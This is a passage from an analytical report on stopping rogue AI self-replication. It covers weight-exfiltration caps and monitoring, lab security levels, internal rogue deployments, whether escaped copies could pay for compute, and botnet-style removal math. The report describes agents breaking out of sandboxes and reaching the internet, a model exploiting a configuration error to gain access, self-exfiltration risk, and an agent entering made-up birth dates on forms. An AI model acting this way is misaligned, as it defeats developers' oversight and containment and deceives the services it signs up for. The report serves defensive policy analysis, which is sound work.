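| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 0.04% | 11% |

OpenAI now aims to stop suspicious activity within about an hour of a monitor flagging it. Its August 2026 incident report sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of the flag. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. In July 2026, the company took eleven days to detect suspicious activity after its agents had reached the internet. With the lower cap, even a response that slow would leave a thief with about a ninth of the file, which is not enough to run the model.

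A long transfer also gives mediocre monitoring many chances to succeed. If the monitors have a 3% chance of noticing the transfer on any given day, a thief has a 74% chance of going unnoticed for ten days but only a 5% chance of going unnoticed for 100. This assumes that each day's chance is independent of the others. If the monitors are not looking at the right part of the network, they will miss the transfer however long it takes.

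Larger models are better protected because they take longer to copy. At ten gigabytes a day, copying a five-terabyte model would take 500 days, but copying the 119-gigabyte open-weight model that Palisade's agents installed would take only twelve.

A cap also can't be lower than the amount of data the company must send out to do business. If a million customers each receive 10,000 words a day, at about six bytes a word, the replies alone come to 60 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a terabyte would take 17 days to send. A cap of ten gigabytes is therefore more realistic for a research cluster, which can work with little outside contact, than for machines that serve customers.

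Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, describes a prototype that checks whether outputs really come from a particular set of weights. By October 2026 the prototype was running on the machines that answer customers. It may help stop weights from leaving, because a company that can verify its replies can let them through and hold all other traffic to a much lower limit.

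### RAND's five security levels

A list of controls does not show which attackers the controls would stop. In 2024 the American research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the strongest attacker a system could probably withstand:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who put in moderate effort or attack whatever is easy.
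- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: ordinary operations by the most capable state-level organisations.
- SL5: operations to which those organisations give top priority.

According to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the researchers identified 38 ways of attacking and estimated which classes of attacker could carry out each one. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Even SL5, the top level, does not guarantee security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which tries to turn SL5 into requirements that data centres can follow, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

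Security levels depend on what attackers can do, so a company can drop a level when attackers improve, even if its defenses stay the same. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheap attacks on the simulated network Zero Energy support this, since a budget that once bought an amateur's attack may now buy a much better one.

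Also, the levels are designed to stop human thieves, as *Securing AI from exfiltration*, from the newsletter multipliercg, makes clear. They don't directly rate how well a company would stop a model from copying out its own weights. Such a model would be most like an insider.

### What developers say they have reached

The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that the companies' levels are not public and gives a personal estimate. Outsiders have to infer the levels from what companies say about their defences.

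Anthropic has its own standard, ASL-3, whose number does not correspond to RAND's. In February 2026, Anthropic described it as protection against most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminal groups and corporate spies, and against unsophisticated insiders. It explicitly excluded state programmes that target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic said that defending against sophisticated insiders and state attackers would require more investment in security than it had made.

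By its own account, Anthropic was below SL4. It also fell short of SL3 to the extent that SL3 requires protection against well-placed insiders. Excluding these insiders matters for replication because an AI agent with lasting access to the systems that process weights would fit Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider if it were a person.

Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it claims to have itself. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February 2026 policy's recommendations for companies include SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

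Anthropic's roadmap shows that much of this work is unfinished. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years, which is when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built a prototype showing how its main work could run under extreme security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not given physical security the same attention. It aims to harden its internal systems broadly by July 1, 2027, completing "a strong majority" of the listed improvements. But it considers it plausible that AI systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so the hardening could come months after the models that most need it. The company promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are now, but says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness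 against future attackers.

Hacking ability is already changing these plans. A commentary on the company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that offensive hacking led to more of the report's changes, including those to the appendix on weight security, than anything else did, even though it is not one of the four threats in Anthropic's policy.

OpenAI's published framework is harder to compare with RAND's levels. Blockport reports that its controls align with general security standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. These standards assess how a company manages security, not which attackers it could stop.

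The SL5 standard published in May 2026 is a first revision, and the SL5 Task Force is still doing research and building prototypes. Companies that wanted to reach this top level would first have to help develop it.

### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

OpenAI's July breakout exposed weaknesses in the same kind of barrier that would have to keep weights in, although it did not involve stolen weights. Many of OpenAI's repairs would help prevent both breakouts and weight theft.

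OpenAI is removing outbound network access across its research clusters, except to a short list of approved destinations. It bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet even indirectly. These workloads now sit behind two separate layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, so a failure in either should not open a way out. Other systems monitor the remaining connections for exfiltration and unusual volumes of data. The company aims to leave few paths out, if any, even for an attacker who controls an entire cluster.

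OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to find when it made this assessment.

In October, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, gives the fullest description of the new system. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), teams of OpenAI's own models now test the barriers by trying to get out. Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt. If the halt system becomes unavailable, output from the most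 capable research models also stops, so disabling the system would not keep one of those models running.

The barriers have failed once since August. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Monitors detected this, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Though only a single case, it is a good reason to have several layers of protection. It also suggests that OpenAI's isolation was not yet dependable enough to keep the weights in on its own, and the company did not claim that its environments were impossible to breach.

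The strictest isolation applies only during research. Once a model passes a safety review, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems. The developer then has to rely more on monitoring and on keeping the weights out of the model's reach.

### A rogue deployment that never leaves

Weight security does not prevent an internal rogue deployment, because no files leave the building and caps on outgoing data have nothing to detect.

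In a February 2026 report, Anthropic assessed both possibilities for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. For self-exfiltration, it rated the extra security around the weights as only a "weak" mitigating factor. It rated monitoring, the model's apparent lack of any inclination to escape, and the limited harm it expected from an escaped Opus 4.6 as "moderate" factors. It also suggested that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it. Anthropic's case thus rested largely on the model being unlikely to try to escape and likely to fail visibly if it did. The company would have to establish both points again for each successor.

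The report downgraded monitoring from "moderate" to "weak" for a lasting internal deployment, because a single successful launch could have serious consequences. It also considered whether staff would notice the missing computing power. Many employees might investigate unexplained use because suitable chips are so valuable, but Anthropic rated this protection "weak" too.

The main defences are closer monitoring and slower internal releases. In February, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code changes and commands that Anthropic's coding agent produced for most employees. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI systems to search them for signs of trouble from people or models. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company also limited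 employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

### Open-weight models and the time that security buys

Open-weight models can be copied without theft, and the best of them are not far behind the models that companies guard. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Hacking ability matters more for replication, and the research group Epoch AI put the gap there at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

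If these gaps persist, then by next summer at the latest, a model that anyone can download will be able to do everything today's best closed model can. Guarding the closed model's weights delays this but cannot prevent it.

The case for guarding the weights anyway is that the delay is useful. If someone stole the weights of the strongest model, the thief would have its abilities at once, and if the thief published them, so would everyone else. While the weights are secure, the developer can study the model, give it to people who find and repair software flaws, and warn others about what is coming. For models not yet on sale, the head start is also longer than the published gaps suggest. Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, adds six weeks to the head start on the model it is holding back, provided nobody steals it.

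The reply is that a few months is not long. Some owners take months to install a single security patch, so a three-month lead could run out before they fix flaws that the new model found on its first day. The lead can also shrink even if no one steals the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the know-how behind a model can't be locked up like a file, because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads. An employee can pass on some of it in a short conversation, and a competitor who learns how to build a similar model doesn't need the original weights.

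I think the case for delay is stronger for hacking than for AI abilities in general, because the gap is about twice as long for hacking and defenders can use the same skill to repair their systems. The gap also affects how useful a cap is. If a cap forced a thief to take 100 days to copy a terabyte, the thief would finish at about the time an open-weight model of similar general ability became available. Stealing a publicly available model would then be almost pointless, even if nobody noticed the theft.

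### Is this stage a choke point?

Under the four tests, whether this stage is a choke point depends on what the defender wants to prevent. A particular guarded model must pass through this stage before it can run on outside machines. But open-weight models bypass it, so the stage fails the first test for AI replication in general.

Developers have good control over this stage, because they are responsible for the weights and have strong commercial reasons to protect them. Their control is not always complete, however. Anthropic, for example, also offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its security depends partly on theirs. Exfiltration attempts should also be visible because the files are large, provided that the monitoring covers every connection.

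The block is much less certain to hold under repeated attempts. Anthropic's description excludes the most capable attackers, and a model got through OpenAI's barriers in September. A low cap would help a great deal, because an intruder who got in once would still have to go unnoticed every day until the transfer was complete. But neither of Anthropic's descriptions of its cap gives a figure, so outsiders cannot work out how many days that would take.

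## Can a rogue system be denied money and computing power?

The weights need to leave the developer only once, but a running copy needs chips, electricity and a network connection for every hour it runs. The system can rent a machine, either directly or through a person acting for it, use one that its owner donates, or take one over without the owner's consent. Only renting needs a steady supply of money, and it is also the route over which banks and cloud companies have the most control.

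### What a copy costs to run

The investor's blog post *How Large is the AI Circle?* gives a spot-market rent of $4.50 an hour for a B200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. A server commonly has eight of these chips, which can hold a terabyte of model weights. The 119-gigabyte open-weight model that agents installed in Palisade's experiment fits on one. Spot prices move with demand, so the table gives only orders of magnitude.

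| Arrangement | Per hour | Per day | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-terabyte model on eight rented chips | $36 | $864 | $25,920 |
| 119-gigabyte model on one rented chip | $4.50 | $108 | $3,240 |
| Cheap model hosted by a company, paid for by use | about $1 | $24 | $720 |

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure in the last row for MiniMax M2.5 under certain configurations. Hosted models are cheap because the host runs many customers' requests through one set of weights at the same time. A rogue system could share costs in the same way. If 36 of its agents shared one eight-chip server, each would cost $1 an hour. But a system that only buys access from a host isn't running its own copy, and the host can stop it by closing the account.

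Qu and colleagues use "self-sovereign agent" for an AI system that pays for its own operation without a human sponsor. To do that, its expected income over some period, E[R], must at least cover its costs over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Inference means computing the model's replies. The other terms are third-party software, rented servers and storage, payment fees, and the cost of repeating failed work.

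The cost of retries can be large. *AutoDataBench* (2026) measured the cost of using AI agents to write training tasks for other models. A usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69 at September 2026 list prices, including the cost of each agent's rejected tasks. Two agents with nearly the same quality score differed in cost by a factor of 2.3. The hourly price of a model is therefore a poor guide to whether it could make a profit.

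A copy that breaks even can keep running, but it needs a surplus to fund another copy. If each copy earns s dollars a day more than it costs to run, and a new copy costs K dollars to set up, one copy needs K/s days to pay for the next. Suppose a copy on a single rented chip earns $150 a day, which leaves $42 after rent. If the cloud company requires a month's rent in advance, the copy needs 77 days to save it. Growth could also slow as the copies multiply, because they would compete for the same customers.

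A system with savings or a donor can run at a loss for a while. If it had no income, $10,000 would pay for the eight-chip server for less than twelve days, or for the single chip for about three months.

### Can AI agents earn the money?

Threat models include income from crime as well as from lawful work. In the published trials, agents ran lawful businesses, so the results do not set an upper limit on what a rogue system could obtain.

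AI agents can make money in simulations. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, which evaluates AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, each model gets a simulated vending machine, $500 and a year to make as much money as possible. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and customers may demand refunds. On the leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that completed Anthropic's test on simulated household devices, finished with $8,314.

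These balances amount to gains of about $41 and $21 a day. Neither would cover the $108 daily rent of one chip, though $41 would cover a hosted model at $1 an hour. The benchmark's scores exclude the cost of running the model. The top scores have been rising by about $820 a month.

Selling to real people has been harder. Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and it lost money in the first phase. By December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models, better tools and compulsory checks on prices and delivery times had largely eliminated the loss-making weeks, and the shop had expanded to New York and London. But its customers were mostly Anthropic employees, and people stocked the shelves, checked purchases and rescued the agent from bad deals. In one case, it was ready to sign a type of onion contract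 that US law has banned since 1958.

Later accounts of AI-run shops conflict. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) in June that agents now run real shops and cafés without a human decision-maker, and said of one AI-run business that humans probably could not do much better. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local news report about a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast. Petersson has a stake in the technology and the reporter described one visit, so neither account is strong evidence about profits.

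Freelance work might suit a rogue system better because it needs no stock or premises. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept each result. When the benchmark came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

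Each Fable 5 attempt had a budget of up to $150. An agent that spent the full budget every time would spend about $950 for each project accepted ($150 ÷ 0.158). The true figure is lower because many attempts cost less than the limit, but an agent that chose projects at random and was paid only for acceptable work would still need well-paid ones. An agent that knew which jobs it could do would spend much less per accepted project, but the benchmark gives little reason to expect agents to know this, because they tended to overrate their own work.

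The benchmark also supplies the client and the brief. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and self-contained. A freelancer also has to find clients, agree on a price and get paid.

### Three trials with real money

The testing company Bottleneck Labs had agents run a whole business. In its first trial, GPT-5.6 Sol ran an existing phone app for 24 hours, with $350 and an unlocked computer. It improved the software but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 to 66 users and earned no new revenue. The headline of *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* puts the loss at $447, of which about $100 came out of the agent's balance.

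The second trial gave seven models $300 each and up to 72 hours to start businesses. Together they sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing from customers. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports spending of about $360 from the agents' accounts and $2,800 on inference, or roughly $133 per agent per day. Almost every agent was idle most of the time, and a rented machine costs the same whether the agent is idle or working.

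In the largest trial, which began on November 30, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All fifteen lost money, from $18 to $503 each, according to the results page for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports a total of 12 sales, $826 in revenue and $2,742 in losses, not counting the cost of running the models.

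| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first largely because it spent little. Claude made nearly all the sales, but it took in only about $44 per business per day and spent more than that on advertising and other costs. The trial lasted only 77 hours, and many sound businesses lose money in their first week. Andon Labs concluded that the models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

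Qu and colleagues mention one reported success, an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would cover a hosted model at $1 an hour, or $168 a week, but not a single rented chip at $756 a week. They see limited evidence that agents can support themselves over long periods, and the trials later in 2026 support that view. A rogue system probably could not earn enough from lawful business today to pay the rent on a large model, but the gap is small enough that better models or cheaper chips could close it.

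### Identity checks, monitoring and frozen accounts

Andon Labs gave each of its fifteen businesses a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments, and Bottleneck Labs provided similar accounts, so none of these agents had to get its own. An escaped system would have to find a sponsor or get an account itself, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested models only on simplified identity checks.

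In a "know your customer" (KYC) check, a company establishes who a customer is before serving them. The company typically verifies the customer's name, address and official documents and, if the customer is a business, finds out who ultimately owns it. US banks have done this for decades. An AI system has no legal identity, so a check that works properly stops it from opening an account unless a real person or company applies on its behalf.

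A KYC check identifies who is responsible for an account, but an agent may be the one using it. If a person deliberately launches a replicating agent and pays its bills, the account can pass every check. The check still gives investigators a name, so the account holder risks being held responsible.

Models also respond differently to such barriers. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms in Andon Labs' trial, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. A form that accepts whatever the customer types works only if the model is honest, so it is a much weaker barrier than a check against documents.

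Once an account is open, a cloud company can monitor how many chips the customer rents, how much data moves and whether the payments look normal, usually without reading the customer's files. In Bottleneck Labs' second trial, email providers automatically limited or blocked some agents' accounts for sending too much mail. But each provider could restrict only its own service, so the agents carried on through others until recipients complained and the researchers halted two of the runs.

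A rogue copy doing quiet work would be harder to spot because many legitimate customers run open-weight models on rented servers around the clock, and from outside, it could look like one of them.

Shutting down a rogue system's server takes effect faster than freezing its money. If a bank freezes the system's account after it has paid for 30 days of server time, the copy can keep running until the 30 days are over. It stops at once if the cloud company switches off the server, however much money the system has. Qu and colleagues therefore see dependence on a particular host or identity-checked account as the choke point for an agent that can pay its own costs but cannot yet replicate.

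Cryptocurrency makes it harder to deny a rogue system money. Whoever holds the cryptographic keys to a wallet controls the money in it, so the owner doesn't need a bank's approval and no bank can freeze the wallet. Qu and colleagues note that some AI and cloud services already accept cryptocurrency. When a buyer pays this way, only the company selling the compute could check who the buyer is.

### The proposed US rule

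*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government require companies that supply computing power for AI, especially cloud companies, to verify their customers' identities. Frontier models need so much computing power that its suppliers are a natural place for oversight, and American companies lead the market. Microsoft had already proposed something similar.

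The US Department of Commerce published a draft rule on January 29, 2024. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), it would mainly require cloud companies to run a formal programme to identify foreign customers and to report transactions in which those customers might train certain large AI models. Baker Botts, another law firm, adds that American providers would be responsible for the foreign companies that resell their services and would have to certify the identity checks to the government every year.

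The rule is still a draft. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from the identity-checking company VOVE ID, says that providers will have a year to comply once the government publishes a final version. Even a rule issued this month would not bind them until the end of 2027. The post also reports that by January 2026 the government had made customer checks a condition of export licences for advanced AI chips. Those conditions govern who receives the chips, and they may not cover a small customer who later rents them for a few hours.

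The draft also fits the replication problem poorly because it was written for other purposes. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024), it would implement an executive order on foreign cyberattacks as well as one on AI. The identity requirement would not cover American customers. The reporting requirement concerns training, but a rogue copy only has to run an already trained model. Eight chips are also a tiny order by the standards of frontier development.

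Cost is a common objection. The Commerce Department believes that many providers already collect the necessary information, but the law firm Gilbert + Tobin suggests this may be "a pious hope" given how much the draft requires. Large cloud companies can spread the expense over many customers, while a small reseller may have to build the whole system for a few hundred. Gilbert + Tobin also points out that the draft would allow bans on individual foreigners or entire countries, which could cut off many customers who have done nothing wrong.

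Identity checks aimed at foreigners affect every customer's privacy, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information, and stored identity documents attract thieves. Closer monitoring might catch more rogue copies, but a provider that inspects every program breaks the confidentiality that customers are partly paying for. A reasonable compromise would be to require strict identity checks only for customers who rent the linked, high-memory chips that a large model needs. This would spare most customers, who rent ordinary servers for websites and databases, but it would miss small models.

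### Machines outside the rental market

A system that takes over machines doesn't pay to rent them, so the inference and cloud terms in the break-even condition fall to nearly zero. The agents in Palisade's experiment and the worm built by Guan and colleagues got their computing power this way, without money or an account.

Control over a hijacked machine depends on where it is. A rogue system that takes over a server rented by a legitimate customer avoids the identity check, because the customer has already passed it, but the cloud company can still switch the server off. A company that owns its server can also switch it off if someone notices the takeover. Owners of household devices such as television boxes could do the same, but most have never checked what is running on them.

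Large models give defenders an advantage. A machine able to run even the 119-gigabyte model rents for about $108 a day, so unauthorised use deprives someone of a valuable resource. Machines with eight linked chips are rarer still, and their operators usually have staff to look after them. Smaller models can run unnoticed on cheaper machines that nobody monitors.

Donated machines raise a different problem, because the owner does not want to stop the copy. An enthusiast who buys suitable hardware can run an open-weight model at home without a cloud account. Qu and colleagues expect that people might launch self-funding agents for profit or as an open-ended experiment. Electricity and internet providers could cut off such a person, but they would need a reason to investigate and probably a court order.

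### The four tests applied

A choke point must be something that every route passes through and that an identifiable party controls. Money does not meet the first condition, because a rogue system can use donated or hijacked machines without paying for them. Computing power does, since every copy has to run somewhere, but it does not meet the second, because no identifiable party controls every machine that could run a copy. Control is more feasible for a frontier-size model, because most machines that can run one at a useful speed are in data centres owned by a limited number of operators. A government that wanted to keep a stolen frontier model from running could approach these operators directly.

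The stage is only moderately visible. Opening an account and paying a bill leave records, but they resemble those of ordinary customers. Hijacking machines leaves no record with a bank or, if the machines are privately owned, with a cloud company.

Checks that each company runs alone have a serious weakness, because an applicant refused by one company can try another that doesn't know about the refusal. Suppose a rogue system has a 5% chance of getting past any one provider's checks and can apply to 50 providers. If each decision is independent, the chance that at least one accepts it is 92%. Now suppose that half of all failed applications lead to a report that reaches every provider, and that the system can't obtain another identity. By the capture formula, its chance of being accepted falls to about 10%, however many providers there are.

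## Can copies be found and removed once they have spread?

A developer can switch off a model that runs on the developer's own machines. If copies are running on other people's machines, defenders have to find each one first, and the copies may multiply during the search. To remove them all, defenders would have to find and shut down copies faster than new ones appear.

### The arithmetic of removal

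Let N be the number of working copies, b the average number of new copies that each one makes per day, and r the fraction of copies that defenders remove per day. The population then changes at the rate

dN/dt = (b − r)N

and after t days its size is

N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − r)t)

A population that doubles every T days has a net growth rate, b − r, of ln 2 ÷ T. Anthropic expects AI replicators on household devices to have a doubling time of days, according to *Anthropic warns small AI models could self-replicate through IoT devices* (2026). If the doubling time is three days, the continuous net rate is 0.693 ÷ 3, or about 23% a day. Because new copies also replicate, this compounds to 26% growth each day. Over 30 days the population doubles ten times and grows about a thousandfold.

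A measured doubling time already reflects current removals, so defenders have to remove additional copies at a rate of more than 23% a day to shrink the population. The table starts from 1,000 copies.

| Additional removals per day | Net growth per day | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | +23% | About 1,000,000 |
| 10% | +13% | 51,000 |
| 20% | +3% | 2,500 |
| 30% | −7% | 130 |
| 40% | −17% | 6 |

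If nobody was removing copies before, a removal rate of 23% a day means a copy lasts 4.3 days on average. If defenders take a week to find and delete a typical copy, new copies will appear faster than they can remove them, however many they delete in total.

Delay matters even more if defenders can remove only a fixed number of copies per day. Suppose an outbreak begins with one copy and a response team can remove 50 a day. A team that starts on day 20 faces about 100 copies, which add 23 a day, and can clear them in under three days. A team that starts on day 24 faces 256 copies, which add 59 a day, and it falls further behind every day.

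If defenders delete 90% of the copies at once but change neither rate, the population returns to its old size in ten days.

The model leaves out two effects that matter over longer periods. Growth slows as vulnerable machines run out, and removals may slow once defenders have deleted the easiest copies to find.

### What came back after botnet takedowns

Nobody has yet had to remove a spreading AI outside a laboratory. The closest evidence comes from botnets, networks of hijacked machines that an operator controls.

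The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. Two months later, a third of all machines still lacked the patch. In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the bodies that administer internet addresses formed a working group. The group took over the addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions. This largely cut off the worm's operators, though two small errors in March let them back into part of the network.

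The machines themselves stayed infected with Conficker. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, counted them for almost six years using records of machines that contacted the seized addresses. Infections kept rising until about the end of 2010, well after the operators had lost control, because the worm could spread without them. The rise seems to have ended only when Conficker ran out of vulnerable machines. Infections then fell by a nearly constant percentage each year, as in the simple model, but in the median country this was only 37%. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, and at the median rate it would take about 30 more years to get down to one.

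Several countries, including Germany, Australia and Japan, had national centres that helped owners clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections fell faster there than elsewhere. Internet providers may have considered the worm harmless once its operators were gone. The researchers think this was a mistake, because an infected machine is open to other malware too. About 15% of the internet addresses they saw in a newer botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in the Conficker records.

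With Emotet, the authorities also cleaned the infected machines. Paganini (2021), in *Operation Reacharound*, reports that investigators from eight countries took over at least 700 of the botnet's servers in January 2021. According to ThreatDown's *TrickBot helps Emotet come back from the dead*, infected computers also received an update that would delete the malware on a set date. Emotet then stayed inactive until November 15, 2021, when its operators began using another botnet, TrickBot, to help rebuild it. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* quotes researchers who thought the new network was not very large. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* dates the first notable increase in infected machines to mid-January 2022, so the operation delayed Emotet's regrowth by about a year.

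TrickBot had itself survived a takedown. In October 2020, a group of companies disabled 94% of its core servers, but Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, at the security company Check Point, counted more than 140,000 victims over the following 11 months. SoS-VO's *In the Fight Against Cybercrime, Takedowns Are Only Temporary* reports that David Monnier, of the security firm Team Cymru, thinks such comebacks should make governments and industry reconsider takedowns. Disrupting one of the world's largest botnets for a year is still worthwhile, particularly if owners use that time to repair their machines.

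The most recent large case involved household devices. On March 19, 2026, American authorities seized internet domains and servers belonging to four botnets, while Canada and Germany acted against the people who ran them. About twenty companies helped. The four botnets, which included Kimwolf and its relative Aisuru, had hijacked more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*.

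Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* measured the seizure's effect on Aisuru, a botnet whose operators used it to flood websites and networks with traffic. They issued about 1,559 attack commands a day in the three weeks before the seizure, and the number fell to zero overnight. When Bitsight detected the botnet again in mid-April, the average was 521 a day, a third of the earlier figure, and it never recovered. Some of the difference may reflect limits on what Bitsight could see rather than a change in the operators' activity. The figures also count attacks, so they don't show how many devices were cleaned.

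Two other measures helped against Kimwolf. In January a security firm publicly disclosed the flaw it was spreading through, which slowed it somewhat (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). In May, Canadian police arrested a man they suspect of building and operating it.

These authorities mostly acted slowly compared with a three-day doubling time. Aisuru emerged in late 2024, more than a year before the seizure. Even the Conficker group, which formed unusually fast, took about two months. With that doubling time, a population would grow a millionfold in 60 days if it could find enough machines.

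### How AI copies would differ

Like Conficker and Kimwolf, an AI replicator on household devices would benefit from owners who rarely check what their devices are running and are slow to repair them. The comparison is misleading in other respects, and some of the differences favour the defenders.

A model's size is the main difference from Conficker that helps defenders. Conficker ran unnoticed on ordinary office and home computers. Security experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights around a monitored network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. Running the model would also occupy expensive chips, giving their owner a reason to investigate.

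Conficker infections declined by 37% a year after the operators had abandoned the worm, when few people saw any urgency in removing it. Defenders would try harder against a spreading AI because it would attract far more attention, and that extra effort would probably make the decline faster. But nobody was trying to rebuild the Conficker botnet, and an AI that replaced its lost copies would decline more slowly.

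Emotet came back after ten months because people rebuilt it. An AI that could do the rebuilding itself might recover faster, though no experiment has measured this. Patching a single flaw might not stop an AI worm either, because it need not rely on a fixed list of flaws.

If an AI were acting without an operator, police would have nobody to arrest. Defenders might also lack a way to count the copies. Asghari and colleagues could track Conficker for years only because infected machines kept connecting to addresses that defenders controlled. Without such a count, a response team would not know b, r or N, and could not tell whether the number of copies was falling.

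If the replicator used an open-weight model, anybody could download the weights and start again after every copy had been removed, much as the Emotet gang did with its own software. The authorities would still have to find whoever launched the replicator.

*Personality self-replicators* considers agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few small text files and rely on a separate language model to do their thinking. Copying these files is much easier than copying weights, so the argument about suspicious traffic does not apply. The author thinks such agents are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but could do harm the way computer viruses do, and could be about as hard to shut down. However, they depend more on outside resources. If a company hosts the model they use, it can cut off all the agents that depend on it.

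### Plans for an emergency

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (RAND, July 2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues reviewed how ready governments and companies were. They found no shared view of which abilities or warning signs matter, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They also warned that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anybody detects it, which is the problem facing the team that starts on day 24.

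Their recommendations mostly concern preparation. Developers should write and rehearse escalation procedures, and governments should consider compulsory incident reports and keep better track of computing resources. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to rogue AI agents.

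*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Xi Jinping called for similar preparation in April 2025, with systems for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The paper finds that AI companies' safety policies, with their tests and planned safeguards, fit well with the proactive phases of China's emergency framework. These policies would help prevent an outbreak but do little to remove copies that have already spread.

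*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND, is the most detailed study of removal itself. It assumes an extreme case in which an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer chose three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

The first option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment this would destroy. A windowless metal building weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data center buildings may shield the equipment inside well. The pulse could also cripple the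 power grid that people need, and other nuclear states could mistake the operation for a first strike.

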